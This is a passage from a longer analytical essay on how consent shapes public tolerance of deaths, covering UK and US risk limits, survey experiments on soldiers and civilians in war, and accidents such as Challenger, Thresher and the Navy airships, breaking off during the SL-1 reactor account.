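Slovic explained public reactions to an accident by what people think it shows about what could happen next, which he called its signal value. This explanation doesn't depend on consent or a large number of deaths. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an enormous reaction if people take it as a warning of something much worse.

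His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. It was still a disaster for the utility that owned the plant and imposed huge costs on the rest of the nuclear industry. A theory based only on who died cannot explain this, because there were no victims to classify.

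Signal value may also explain why Americans kept flying even though falling aircraft debris had killed bystanders. People were used to aircraft and learned nothing new from one more death.

People's concern for their own safety could produce the pattern that the consent explanation predicts. A jet hitting an apartment building shows everyone who lives under the flight path that they are at risk too, while most people learn little about their own danger when a spacecraft kills its crew, because they were never going to board one. The public might therefore react more strongly to the residents' deaths without considering what the pilot had agreed to. One way to separate the two explanations is to study reactions to the deaths of conscripts, who haven't consented but whose deaths don't signal much danger to people too old to be drafted.

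### British limits for workers and the public

Regulators have to set limits on risk before psychologists have separated all these traits. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives different limits for workers and for the public. It is guidance, not a statute, but it explains how the regulator applies the law.

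The agency distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is. Even when a plant meets the limits, its operator must still keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means improving safety until the cost is out of proportion to the gain.

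The agency would normally tolerate a risk of death for workers of at most 1 in 1,000 per year. It based this limit on the risks that large groups of British workers already faced. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced higher risks. This is Starr's method again, and it has the same weakness. A dangerous job may stay dangerous because the people doing it cannot find other work.

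The limit is also fairly high. A worker who spent 40 years at the limit would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from the job, and Hauck said he would not have taken that chance on a shuttle flight. In practice few people came near the limit. The agency put the average radiation risk to workers at nuclear power stations at 1 in 10,000 a year or lower.

The limit for a member of the public living near a large industrial plant is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, a tenth of the limit for workers. The agency judged that the public's limit had to be at least that much lower, and noted that 1 in 10,000 was about the average person's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. It adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in southwest England. It saw no reason to spend more money on safety when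 the risk was below about 1 in a million.

Consent is part of the agency's reasoning. It observes that people do not bear major industrial risks "of their own free will", and that they demand that these risks be much lower than the ones they choose. It estimates that someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. That is 100 times the public limit for a plant, but the agency does not propose to stop people from climbing.

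But fairness also matters. A dam endangers the people living just below it, while many of those who benefit live farther away. No regulator can get every person at risk to agree, so the agency wants public discussion and elected institutions to decide whether the risk is worth taking. This is a kind of collective consent, but it also exposes residents who voted against the dam to the risk.

### American limits for rocket launches

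U.S. law makes a similar distinction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, a company may not begin a commercial launch unless the risk to people outside the rocket is low enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses these launches, sets two kinds of limit on this risk.

The collective limit applies to expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if it were repeated many times. For the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 launches that each just met it would be expected to cause one casualty in total. The individual limit applies to the person in the most danger, whose chance of becoming a casualty may not exceed 1 in a million per launch.

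A separate category covers "neighboring operations personnel", who have essential work to do at the launch site or an adjacent one but no part in that particular launch. They chose to work near rockets, though they did not agree to the risk from this one. The rules allow each of them ten times the individual risk allowed for an ordinary member of the public, the same ratio that the Health and Safety Executive uses for workers and the public.

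| Who bears the risk | UK guidance: one person's chance of death per year | US rules: one person's chance of becoming a casualty per launch | US rules: expected casualties in the whole group per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers (in the US, neighboring operations personnel) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| General public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People aboard | Does not apply | No limit | No limit |

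British and American rules both use a figure of 1 in 10,000, but for different risks. The British figure is one person's risk over a year, while the American figure is the combined risk to everyone on the ground from one launch. The American rules also limit the risk to any one person, which is easier to compare with the British limit. Someone who lived beside a launch site and faced that maximum risk from each of 100 launches a year would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year. This equals the British limit, although the American rules count serious injuries as well as deaths.

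The collective limit protects neighboring workers as a group, even though they have accepted some danger as part of their job. It is only twice the public's limit, so 20 workers at the maximum individual risk of 1 in 100,000 would use up the whole allowance of 2 in 10,000. A launch company with 100 such workers nearby would have to keep most of them well below the individual limit.

The rules also require a company to guard against accidents that could hurt many people, even when they are unlikely. The company can use a system that ends the flight if the rocket strays off course, or show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. This extra protection reflects the public's fear of catastrophe more than any idea of consent.

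### The shuttle measured against the public limit

The space shuttle's record gives a rough idea of how much more danger the United States has accepted for volunteers than for the public. Fourteen people died in 135 shuttle flights, or about 0.10 deaths per flight. The limit for the public is 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. The first figure is about 1,000 times the second, which matches Starr's ratio only by coincidence.

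The comparison is loose because it sets actual deaths against the casualties a rule permits. The number of deaths depended partly on luck, and all 14 came from two accidents. The public limit applies to the casualties forecast for a launch, and the forecast may be far below the limit. The rule also counts serious injuries, and it never applied to the shuttle, because it governs launches that the FAA licenses and the shuttle was a government vehicle.

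Small changes in method also change the ratio a lot. The Code of Federal Regulations sets separate limits for launch and reentry, each at 1 in 10,000. A shuttle flight involved both, so one could fairly double the allowance, which halves the ratio to about 500. Comparing individuals instead raises the ratio to about 15,000. Everyone aboard died on 2 of the shuttle's 135 flights, so an astronaut had about a 1.5 percent chance of dying on each flight, while the limit for one member of the public during a launch is 1 in a million.

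A better comparison would use the shuttle's actual danger to people on the ground. The Columbia study gave a 9 to 24 percent chance that the breakup would seriously injure at least one of them. One of the shuttle's 134 reentries ended in a breakup, since Challenger was lost on the way to orbit. Multiplying that rate by the chance of injury gives very roughly 0.0007 to 0.0018 casualties per flight, about 7 to 18 times the present limit for a commercial reentry.

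The Columbia breakup killed seven astronauts, while the expected number of casualties on the ground was perhaps 0.09 to 0.24. On these figures, the crew bore roughly 30 to 80 times as much of the danger as the whole public below. The split is still very uneven, but much less so than 1,000 to 1. The ratio comes from a single accident over a mostly rural part of Texas, and would have been smaller if the shuttle had broken up over Houston.

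The crew's share was high partly because astronauts sit inside the vehicle and most of the land under its path is empty. Some of the gap would exist even if nobody had thought about consent, so the size of the gap can't show how much a government values consent.

### Passengers who sign a warning

The law relies much more on consent for people aboard a commercial spacecraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, updated on 17 November 2026, Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of those aboard until 1 January 2028. Companies must tell everyone aboard about the risks in writing, but the law sets no maximum chance of death.

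Congress began this moratorium, known as the "learning period", in 2004 to give a new industry room to develop. It was meant to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times. Consent therefore isn't the only reason passengers have less protection than the public. Lawmakers were also willing to let paying customers bear more risk so that the industry could grow.

The FAA can still set requirements for a spacecraft's crew, including medical screening and qualifications, because it considers the crew part of the system that keeps the public safe. A pilot who collapses at the controls endangers people on the ground. So some of the rules that protect the crew exist mainly to protect bystanders.

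Whether to let the moratorium end has long been disputed. In 2023 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that assessed the industry for the FAA, recommended letting it expire, and the FAA told Congress that it was ready for a new safety framework. In April 2025 a committee that the FAA had set up to gather the industry's views disagreed, seeing no urgent need for new rules because the industry was still at an early stage. The FAA has estimated that final rules could take effect around April 2028 if Congress does not extend the moratorium again.

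Under an exception to the moratorium, the FAA may restrict or ban a design or practice that has seriously injured or killed someone, or that has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so, even if the passengers gave written consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that a high-profile accident could also put pressure on Congress and the FAA to create a full set of rules quickly, whether or not anyone was ready for them. Its analysts evidently think the public might demand action even when the passengers had read and accepted a warning.

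There is little evidence so far. In 2014 a test flight of a commercial spacecraft killed one pilot and injured another, and Congress has since extended the moratorium, most recently to 2028. This fits premise 2, since the pilot who died was a professional. But no commercial mission has yet killed a tourist or a government astronaut, so Congress has not had to decide how much weight to give a paying passenger's signed consent after a fatal accident.

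## Whether a soldier's consent changes public support

Surveys of real hazards can't isolate consent, because risks that nobody chose also tend to be ones that people dread and can't control. An experiment can do better by giving people the same story with one detail changed. Political scientists have run such experiments about war, where the dead may be volunteers, conscripts or civilians. If premise 2 is right, people should support a military operation more when the soldiers are willing than when conscripts or civilians are going to die.

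### The four-country experiment

Krebs, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, surveyed 1,089 people in France, 1,624 in Israel, 2,448 in the UK and 2,451 in the US. Outside Israel, participants read a news article about a soldier who might soon go to Martesia, an invented country under attack across its southern border. The government always argued that intervening would honor a treaty, strengthen international law and serve the nation's interests. Depending on the version, the soldier had enlisted because he needed to pay the bills, was desperate and saw no other way out, was a patriot, or felt a duty as a citizen. A control group read about Martesia's population and climate instead.

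The Israeli version featured an officer because most enlisted soldiers in Israel are conscripts. The operation was a raid to kill a terrorist commander in Lebanon. This version included only two motives, pay and a mixture of patriotism and duty.

The researchers told participants why the soldier had enlisted, not whether he wanted to go, because participants told the latter might have assumed that he knew something about the operation's chances. His reason for enlisting carries no such information, and earlier research had found that people expect patriotic soldiers to approve of being deployed and soldiers who enlisted for money to disapprove. The method did change beliefs about whether the soldier approved. In the US, 32 percent of those who read about a patriotic or dutiful soldier thought it "very likely" that he approved of the mission, against 13 percent of those who read about a soldier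 with one of the other motives. In Israel the figures were 42 and 20 percent.

Participants rated their own support for the operation from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating and two measures of how a soldier's willingness affected it. The middle columns compare people who thought the soldier's approval "very likely" with people who thought it "very unlikely", before and after controlling for politics, background and attitudes to the military. The last column compares people who read about a patriotic or dutiful soldier with people who read about one who enlisted for pay or out of desperation.

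| Country | Average support | Gap by belief about the soldier's approval | Same gap, with controls | Effect of the soldier's motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.23 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Israel | 5.74 | 1.48 | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| UK | 4.17 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| US | 4.54 | 1.17 | 0.87 | Not reported |

Support for the operation differs widely between participants who believed the soldier approved of it and those who did not. With controls, these gaps generally exceed those associated with age, ideology or hawkishness. But the researchers randomly assigned the soldier's stated motive, not participants' beliefs about his approval, and someone who likes an operation may assume that the soldier likes it too. Krebs and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because those beliefs also depended on his stated motive and on what participants already thought about why soldiers enlist. Neither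 could result from liking the operation.

This argument shows that the soldier's motive affected what people believed about him, but not that people rarely projected their own views onto him. The part of the argument about earlier opinions is also weak, because the appendix by Krebs and colleagues shows that those opinions explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in perceived approval. The link was not statistically significant in France or the UK.

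The effect of the motive is more reliable evidence, and it is small. Only the Israeli figure of 0.18 points is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers had expected modest effects because they designed an operation most people would like and only hinted at the soldier's opinion. Support might have changed more if the soldier had openly objected.

The experiment also tests a rather loose form of consent. Every soldier in it had volunteered, but participants weren't told whether he knew the odds or could still refuse, two of the conditions for valid consent. Approving of a mission also isn't the same as accepting its risks. A soldier can willingly fight in a war he thinks is foolish, or support a war and hope that somebody else gets sent. The motives were not cleanly divided between free and unfree, either. The dutiful British soldier, who was supposed to seem willing,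 said he felt he had "no choice but to serve".

### Performance, empathy and debt

People might care about a soldier's willingness for reasons unrelated to consent. Krebs and colleagues tested three explanations.

One possible explanation is that willing soldiers may fight better, which would give a person who cares only about winning a reason to prefer them. In France, Israel and the UK, participants who thought the soldier approved of the operation expected him to perform better. The US survey did not include this question. The researchers estimated that this expectation accounted for 30 to 36 percent of the link between his perceived approval and public support. If the consent explanation relied on this mechanism, it would not apply to bystanders, such as residents of Remscheid, because they are not expected to fight.

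Another explanation is that people who readily share the feelings of others may be reluctant to send someone into danger against his will. If so, the soldier's motive should matter more to them than to less empathetic people. The researchers tested this only in France and the UK, because they learned of the standard empathy questionnaires after running the other two surveys. The questionnaires measured participants' concern for other people and how readily they took another person's perspective.

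The clearest result came from Britain, where support among the least concerned participants was about 0.5 points higher when the soldier had enlisted for pay or out of desperation. Among the most concerned it was about 0.2 points lower. These opposite reactions may help explain why the average British effect was zero. Perspective-taking made no significant difference to support in Britain, and neither concern nor perspective-taking did in France. Krebs and colleagues write that the French result became significant once they dropped participants who had failed a comprehension check, but their appendix shows this only for whether concerned participants thought the soldier approved, not for their own support for the operation.

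Only one of the four main tests of empathy's effect on support was significant. The researchers call this fairly strong support for the consent mechanism, which seems to overstate the result. Battlefield performance explained less than half of the link between perceived approval and support. Consent could explain the rest, but so could projection.

The third explanation is social debt. The public may feel that it owes more to soldiers who serve for less than their labor is worth, and may therefore give their opinions more weight. Patriots, dutiful citizens and desperate recruits would all be owed this debt, while a soldier who enlisted for the pay and benefits would already have been paid fairly. The researchers rejected this theory because it predicts that the opinion of the soldier who enlisted for pay should hardly matter, and it mattered about as much as the others'.

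### What a draft changes

A draft is a stronger test of whether consent matters than a soldier's motive is, because a draft takes away the freedom to refuse. In an experiment reported in *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) found that Americans supported a war less if it would involve conscription. Premise 2 predicts this result, but they attributed it to self-interest, because a draft can reach survey respondents or their children.

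The Vietnam draft offers evidence that self-interest affects support for a war. In 1969 the United States began drafting men by lottery, and those with low numbers were the most likely to be called up. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientists Erikson and Stoker found that in 1982 and 1997 men with low numbers still had a less favorable opinion of the war than men with high numbers. The men differed in how much danger the draw had put them in, but none had agreed to enter the lottery, so consent can't explain the difference in their opinions.

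Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. *Citizens to Soldiers* (Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner, 2022) compared reactions to a war fought by a standing volunteer force, by draftees, or with mobilized reserves. A draft lowered support and calling up the reserves did not, although a call-up, like a draft, should affect more people and suggest a bigger war. People who expected a greater personal burden were no less supportive, while people who expected more casualties were. Much of the difference between the three policies remained unexplained, and the researchers suspect that norms and values played a part. Consent is a good candidate, because reservists agreed in advance that the government could call them up and draftees made no such agreement.

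Fairness is another possible explanation. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea from the North. The prospect of a draft significantly lowered support among Democrats, but by less if they read that it would spread the sacrifice more equally. Republicans did not respond significantly to either piece of information. A second experiment described a war to overthrow a regime behind a terrorist attack that had killed dozens of American service members. Peace Science Digest's summary, *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*, reports that a draft lowered support in both parties in this scenario, and that the promise of equal sacrifice again raised support among Democrats. A fairer draft is no more voluntary than an unfair one, so these Democrats were reacting to something other than consent.

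It is also unclear how much these attitudes restrain governments. Margulies notes in *Drafting restraint* that there is little evidence that countries with conscription start fewer conflicts, although the opinion studies suggest they would.

*Conscription Systems, Political Survival, and Battlefield Deaths* (Atkinson, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) classifies the armies in wars since 1800 as volunteer, universally conscripted or selectively conscripted. Selective conscription lets a government exempt the groups whose support it needs. Countries that used it suffered on average about 13,000 more battlefield deaths per war than the others, nearly triple the baseline rate. In the Vietnam War, before the draft lottery, deaths were 32 percent higher among soldiers from American counties where elections were not close than among those from competitive counties. The gap closed after the lottery made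 it harder to protect particular voters.

The highest losses were among people who had not consented and had little political influence. If consent made deaths easier for a government to bear, volunteer armies should have had the highest losses. This is a correlation across very different wars, and volunteer armies may also avoid losses because trained recruits are expensive to replace. Still, the pattern suggests that a government may survive some deaths easily because the victims' families and neighbors can't do much to punish it, rather than because the victims consented. That could be as true of poor villagers under a rocket's path as of conscripts.

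### Why the deaths of volunteers stay costly

Many Western countries have ended conscription since the 1960s, and scholars expected their publics to become less sensitive to military deaths because fewer voters would know a soldier. In 1977 the sociologist Charles Moskos argued that service in a volunteer army was becoming just a job. People who take a dangerous job presumably know about the danger. But the deaths of volunteers have done more political damage than this reasoning implies, which the consent explanation does not easily account for.

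Krebs, Ralston and Rapport (2021) proposed in *Why They Fight* that the public judges how willing soldiers are to fight partly by why it thinks they enlisted. A volunteer army has to compete with civilian employers, so it advertises pay, training and benefits. In their account, this leads people to see soldiers as workers who needed the money and who deploy because their contracts require it. Ending the draft may therefore have made soldiers look less willing to fight, even though it gave them a choice about enlisting.

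Americans who saw the soldier as a patriot or a good citizen were more supportive of a proposed operation than those who thought he had enlisted for material benefits or for lack of other options. The data are observational, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who hold each belief.

The theory also predicts that countries where more people think soldiers enlist for money should be warier of using them, but the four-country surveys show little sign of this. Half of the British participants thought that soldiers enlist mainly for pay and benefits, compared with 26 percent of the French, yet average support for the Martesia operation was almost identical in the two countries. This result doesn't support the theory, but Britain and France differ in too many other ways for it to refute the theory.

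If the theory is right, a volunteer professional's death is easier for the public to accept when the work looks like a calling. Most people probably assume that astronauts badly want to fly, but they may wonder whether a private from a poor town had better options. Consent could therefore have done more to preserve public support for the space shuttle than it does for an unpopular war, even though the astronauts and soldiers all volunteered.

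### Foreign civilians

Civilians in a war zone are much closer to bystanders than conscripts are. Johns and Davies ran four experiments in 2010 on how civilian deaths affect support for military action (*Civilian casualties and public support for military action*). Two were run in both the US and Britain, with 2,072 Americans in the US survey, and two in Britain only.

In the first experiment's scenario, the government wanted to bomb factories linked to a secret nuclear weapons program. Some participants read that the strikes would kill about 100 civilians, others read 3,000, and a control group read nothing about deaths. Support was lower when the toll was higher, though in Britain 100 deaths made no significant difference. This pattern held whether the target country was Christian or Muslim, and whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship.

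In the second experiment, participants considered air strikes on an Iranian nuclear facility that would kill 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 people. Support fell between 50 and 500 deaths, stayed fairly flat up to 5,000, and fell again at 50,000. Describing the dead as "ordinary Iranians" instead of "civilian casualties" had no significant overall effect, and in Britain neither did calling them innocent or mentioning women and children. This is some evidence against the consent explanation. If people object to civilian deaths because the victims had no part in the matter, a reminder of that should have made some difference, although innocence isn't quite the same as not having consented.

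In the third, Britons read a newspaper story about a British air strike that had already killed either 10 or 100 civilians, with details about one of them. Those told of the higher toll rated the strike about a third of a point less justified, but did not feel significantly more uncomfortable. People felt more uncomfortable when the story described a woman instead of a man, but they did not judge the strike less justified. So the death of a sympathetic bystander may upset the public without turning it against the program responsible.

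The fourth experiment, with 2,605 Britons, compared soldiers with civilians. The proposed intervention would kill between 5 and 5,000 people, either British service members or civilians in the foreign country. Support, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell by 0.09 points for each of the nine steps up in military deaths and by about 0.05 for each step up in civilian deaths. Over the whole range, it fell by roughly 0.8 points for soldiers and 0.45 for civilians. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

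Premise 2 alone would predict a larger effect from the civilian deaths, since the soldiers had volunteered and the civilians had not. The obvious reason this didn't happen is that the soldiers were British and the civilians were foreigners. Loyalty to one's own country seems to have outweighed any extra concern for people who never accepted the risk. After Remscheid, both national loyalty and that concern favored the residents, because the pilot was a foreigner and the protests took place in the residents' own country.

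People in a war zone can also consent to an intervention as a group. *A Matter of Principle* describes an experiment in which 3,360 Americans each judged ten hypothetical military interventions whose features varied at random. Respondents were significantly more supportive when the local population consented. This is some of the better evidence that the public cares whether outsiders consent. But a population that welcomes foreign troops has not agreed to be killed by them, and respondents may also have taken its welcome as a sign that the intervention would succeed.

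### From wars to accidents

Participants in almost all of these experiments judged an operation that had not begun, when opponents can still hope to prevent it. By the time of an accident, the program already exists, and stopping it may mean abandoning a half-built space station or a defense commitment. People who plan a war also expect some deaths, whereas after a crash people ask who was careless.

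The newspaper experiment comes closer, because the strike was over and the civilian deaths were unintended. In a real case of the same kind, the US Air Force bombed a bunker at Amiriyah in Iraq in 1991 and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. Johns and Davies cite a poll in which 92 percent of Americans had heard about the bombing, yet support for the war did not fall. The dead were foreigners in an enemy country during a popular war, so a crash in an American suburb could easily have had a different effect.

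None of these studies compares crew deaths with bystander deaths in the same accident. An experiment could do so by describing one military crash with six deaths and telling some participants that the dead were the crew and others that they were local residents. All participants would then say whether the flights should resume, resume under limits or stop. A third group could be told that the dead were conscripted crew, which would help separate concern about consent from people's fear for their own homes.

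## Accidents that killed crews and operators

Premise 3 is that programs continued because people find volunteers' deaths easier to accept. The strongest version of this premise is that accepting the risk is enough to protect a program, so every program should survive an accident that kills only willing participants. OceanGate did not survive the loss of the Titan, but it was a small company running out of money. Government programs are a better test, since a government can usually pay for another vessel if it wants one.

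Accidents that killed only crews or operators can show whether consent was enough for a program to survive, and what else the surviving programs had in common. Finding out whether consent helped would require comparing them with accidents that killed bystanders.

### Four accidents that did not end a program at once

| Accident | Deaths | Who died | Stand-down | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine Thresher, 1963 | 129 | 112 Navy officers and sailors, 17 civilian technicians | None, but the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive | Restricted at first, then absorbed |
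| Apollo 1, 1967 | 3 | Professional astronauts | About 20 months without a crewed flight | Absorbed |
| Challenger, 1986 | 7 | Six astronauts and a teacher | 32 months | Restricted: NASA shelved plans to fly private citizens |
| Columbia, 2003 | 7 | Six NASA astronauts and an Israeli payload specialist | About 30 months | Restricted, then ended in 2011 |

The Apollo 1 crew died on 27 January 1967, when fire broke out in their cabin during a test on the launch pad. According to a 2005 article in the magazine Resources, NASA did not consider the test hazardous because it was only a simulation, so there was no emergency equipment or rescue crew at the pad. The three men had accepted the danger of flying to the Moon, but it is less clear that they had accepted the danger of a ground test in a sealed capsule.

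The Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-diving test east of Cape Cod. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Thresher (SSN-593)* lists 17 civilian technicians among the dead, about 13 percent of the total. They were aboard for work but were not submariners. The Navy kept its other submarines at sea. According to an admiral's 2003 testimony to Congress, published by SpaceRef, it immediately limited how deep every submarine could dive until it understood the loss.

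The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a program that checks every part of a submarine that keeps the sea out. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), from the Navy command responsible for ships, reports that the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of World War I and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The submarine force had survived many fatal accidents before the Thresher, so the Navy had little reason to think that one more would end it.

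The Thresher's crew may not have understood their risk any better than the Titan's passengers did. A volunteer research team that studied the Navy's records thinks the underlying cause of the sinking was a failure to appreciate the danger of nearly doubling the maximum depth, from 700 feet to 1,300, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Was Thresher Ready for Sea?*

### A teacher aboard Challenger

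Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Christa McAuliffe, who was aboard through NASA's Teacher in Space Project, had volunteered and trained for only that mission, but she was not a professional astronaut. If the public accepts the deaths of professionals more easily than those of other volunteers, Challenger should have damaged support for the shuttle more than Columbia did.

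Gallup's *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003) reports that in March 1986, after the Challenger accident, 80 percent of Americans wanted the shuttle program to continue, and 82 percent did the day after the Columbia accident. People were also similarly distressed. After Challenger, 63 percent told the pollster Louis Harris that they felt deeply upset, compared with 58 percent in Gallup's Columbia poll, which had a margin of error of five points.

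Gallup's question about continuing the shuttle mentioned the accidents, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. The closest earlier figure is from a 1981 Harris poll, cited by the National Space Society, in which 63 percent thought it worthwhile to spend several billion dollars developing the shuttle. Gallup did ask about spending on the space program before and after each accident.

| Spending on the space program should | Early 1984 | January 1986, after Challenger | December 1999 | February 2003, after Columbia |
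|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 21% | 26% | 16% | 24% |
| Stay the same | 48% | 50% | 49% | 56% |
| Fall or end | 28% | 19% | 34% | 16% |

Support for spending rose after the deaths. Part of the rise in 2003 may come from the wording, since the earlier questions mentioned that taxpayers bear the cost and the 2003 question did not. But the wording was the same in 1984 and 1986. The consent explanation predicts that people will tolerate such deaths, but not that they will want to spend more because of them. Sympathy for the crew and NASA seems a more likely reason for the rise.

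That sympathy may not last. In June 2005 Gallup found that support for continuing the shuttle had slipped to 74 percent. The shuttle flew again a month later, and news of another problem with its insulation came out during the mission. The Japan Times' *He hops onto a shuttle, jumps off to a media shuffle* (2005) reports a CBS poll after the launch in which 59 percent called the shuttle "worth continuing", which CBS described as a new low. Gallup and CBS asked different questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, support looked weaker after this launch, on a flight where nobody died, than it had the day after seven people were killed.

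Most people also wanted private citizens to keep flying. In an ABC poll taken within days of the Challenger accident, 72 percent said that civilians such as McAuliffe should still join shuttle crews (Los Angeles Times, *Space Program Still Popular, Poll Finds*, 1986). Gallup's figure in March was 69 percent (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986).

NASA shelved those flights anyway. According to O'Hare, in *The Challenger tragedy and the death of safe space*, no other teacher flew for 21 years. The next was Barbara Morgan, McAuliffe's backup, who was by then a professional astronaut. So the accident led to a restriction that most of the public had not asked for. NASA may have feared the reaction to a second teacher's death, or decided that it should not expose private citizens to a risk it had so badly misjudged.

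Opinion later moved toward NASA's position. The Southeast Missourian's *Support for shuttle, space exploration steady despite accidents* reports a July 2005 poll in which 56 percent would allow civilians on the shuttle and 38 percent would not. Right after Challenger, nearly two-thirds would have allowed them.

McAuliffe's death doesn't seem to have lengthened the stand-down much either, since the shuttle's two stand-downs differed by only about two months. But a stand-down lasts at least as long as the investigation and repairs take, so it is a poor measure of public anger.

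### What NASA told the astronauts about the seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber seals called O-rings to stop hot gas from leaking through the joints. Cold weather on the morning of the launch made the seals stiff. Gas escaped and burned into the main fuel tank.

Engineers had worried about the seals for more than two years, but senior astronauts told the Rogers Commission in April 1986 that they had not known of the problem (*Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986). Paul Weitz, deputy chief of the Astronaut Office, confirmed this for himself and his colleagues, none of whom had heard that NASA was already considering redesigning the joint.

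Robert Crippen, who had commanded three shuttle flights, knew slightly more. He had represented the astronauts at a review where managers mentioned that gas had leaked past a seal on an earlier flight, but he said they presented it as not "that much of a big deal". He did not know that NASA had reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup seal, and said he would have taken the leak much more seriously if he had known the full problem.

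The crew could have refused to launch. Crippen testified that the commander and the pilot each had to give a final "go", and he had no doubt that a refusal from them would have stopped the launch. When there was a problem with the hatch, Challenger's commander, Dick Scobee, asked for someone to inspect it, and NASA sent someone. He could have objected to the seals in the same way, but only if he had known about them.

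The crew had never heard of the problem. According to Crippen, neither had several layers of NASA management, so managers were not simply keeping it secret from astronauts. But the Rogers Commission found that NASA had minimized the joint problems in briefings and reports, and that both the agency and its contractor eventually treated them as an acceptable risk.

It is unclear whether knowing about the seal problem would have changed the crew's decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *Four Break Silence on Accident*, Henry Hartsfield said he was "surprised and angry" to learn that seals had been damaged on two of his three flights, and he would not want to fly again until NASA fixed them. Joe Engle, who had also flown with damaged seals, was not angry, but he wished that the people deciding on launches had seen the problem more clearly. Both men spoke after the accident, when it was much easier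 to see how serious the damage had been.

The Commission's hearings were under way when Gallup polled Americans in March, and four in five still wanted the shuttle to continue. Many may not have followed the testimony, but support for the program evidently did not require proof that the crew had given informed consent.

Consent could also protect a program largely apart from public opinion, because a program needs people willing to make the next flight. William Rogers, who chaired the Commission, said that the shuttle would succeed only if its astronauts had confidence in it. NASA changed its practice to give them better information. A representative of the Astronaut Office began attending technical meetings across the agency, according to a January 2026 article in the Concord Monitor. Resources reports that the number of fully qualified candidates stayed the same or rose after the shuttle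 accidents. If candidates had stopped applying, or if current astronauts had agreed with Hartsfield and NASA had not fixed the seals, public support would not have given the shuttle a crew.

### Akron and Macon

The US Navy's airship program ended even though it had plenty of willing crew. The Akron and the Macon were nearly 800 feet long and could launch small airplanes in flight to scout for the fleet. The Akron crashed in a storm off New Jersey on 4 April 1933. A naval airship history from ALC Press gives the death toll as 73. The dead included Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, who had pushed for both airships.

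Congress considered whether the Navy should stop using airships. Its *Report of the Joint Committee to Investigate Dirigible Disasters* (1934) comes close to making the consent argument. It says that the survivors of American airship disasters all still believed in airships and wanted to serve on them again. It also compares the losses with the early deaths in submarines, railways and airplanes, and recommends that the Navy continue. The airship Macon had entered service in June 1933.

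On 12 February 1935 a gust tore off the Macon's upper fin near the California coast, and the airship came down in the Pacific. Two of the 83 people aboard died. This much smaller loss of life ended the rigid airship program, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Macon (ZRS-5)*. President Franklin Roosevelt announced that he would not recommend more federal spending on airships for the time being, the Dominion's *Vivid Stories* (1935) reported.

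The Durand Committee (1936), a panel of engineers and scientists that advised the Navy, agreed unanimously that airship construction should continue. It wrote that people had accepted deaths as part of developing the airplane, and that better design and weather forecasting could make airships acceptably safe.

The Navy had other reasons to stop. It had already retired its only other large airship, the Los Angeles, to save money, so the Macon's loss left it with none flying. In 1932, before either crash, the commander of the fleet's scouting force had advised against spending more on airships because the Akron's performance in exercises had not impressed him. The Macon did some useful scouting, but umpires repeatedly ruled that the enemy had shot it down.

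The airships' basic problem, the curator Tom Crouch says in Air & Space Magazine's *The Akron and Macon's Hail Mary Pass*, was that they were huge, silver and slow, so an enemy would see them coming. Time's *Hopeful Experiment* reports that by the late 1930s two of the Navy's most senior admirals were telling Congress that airships had no demonstrable military value, however well they flew. Roosevelt ordered one more, but only a small experimental ship.

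The strong version of premise 3 is false. The airships' crews were willing, and a congressional committee counted that in the program's favor, but the program still closed after an accident that killed only two crew members.

### The SL-1 reactor

SL-1 was a small Army reactor in Idaho, a prototype for power plants at remote Arctic radar stations. On 3 January 1961, after maintenance, three military operators were reconnecting a control rod, which slows the nuclear reaction. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024), the job required them to lift the rod about three inches by hand. It came up much too far, and the surge of heat turned water into steam that drove the reactor vessel nine feet into the air. All three men died.

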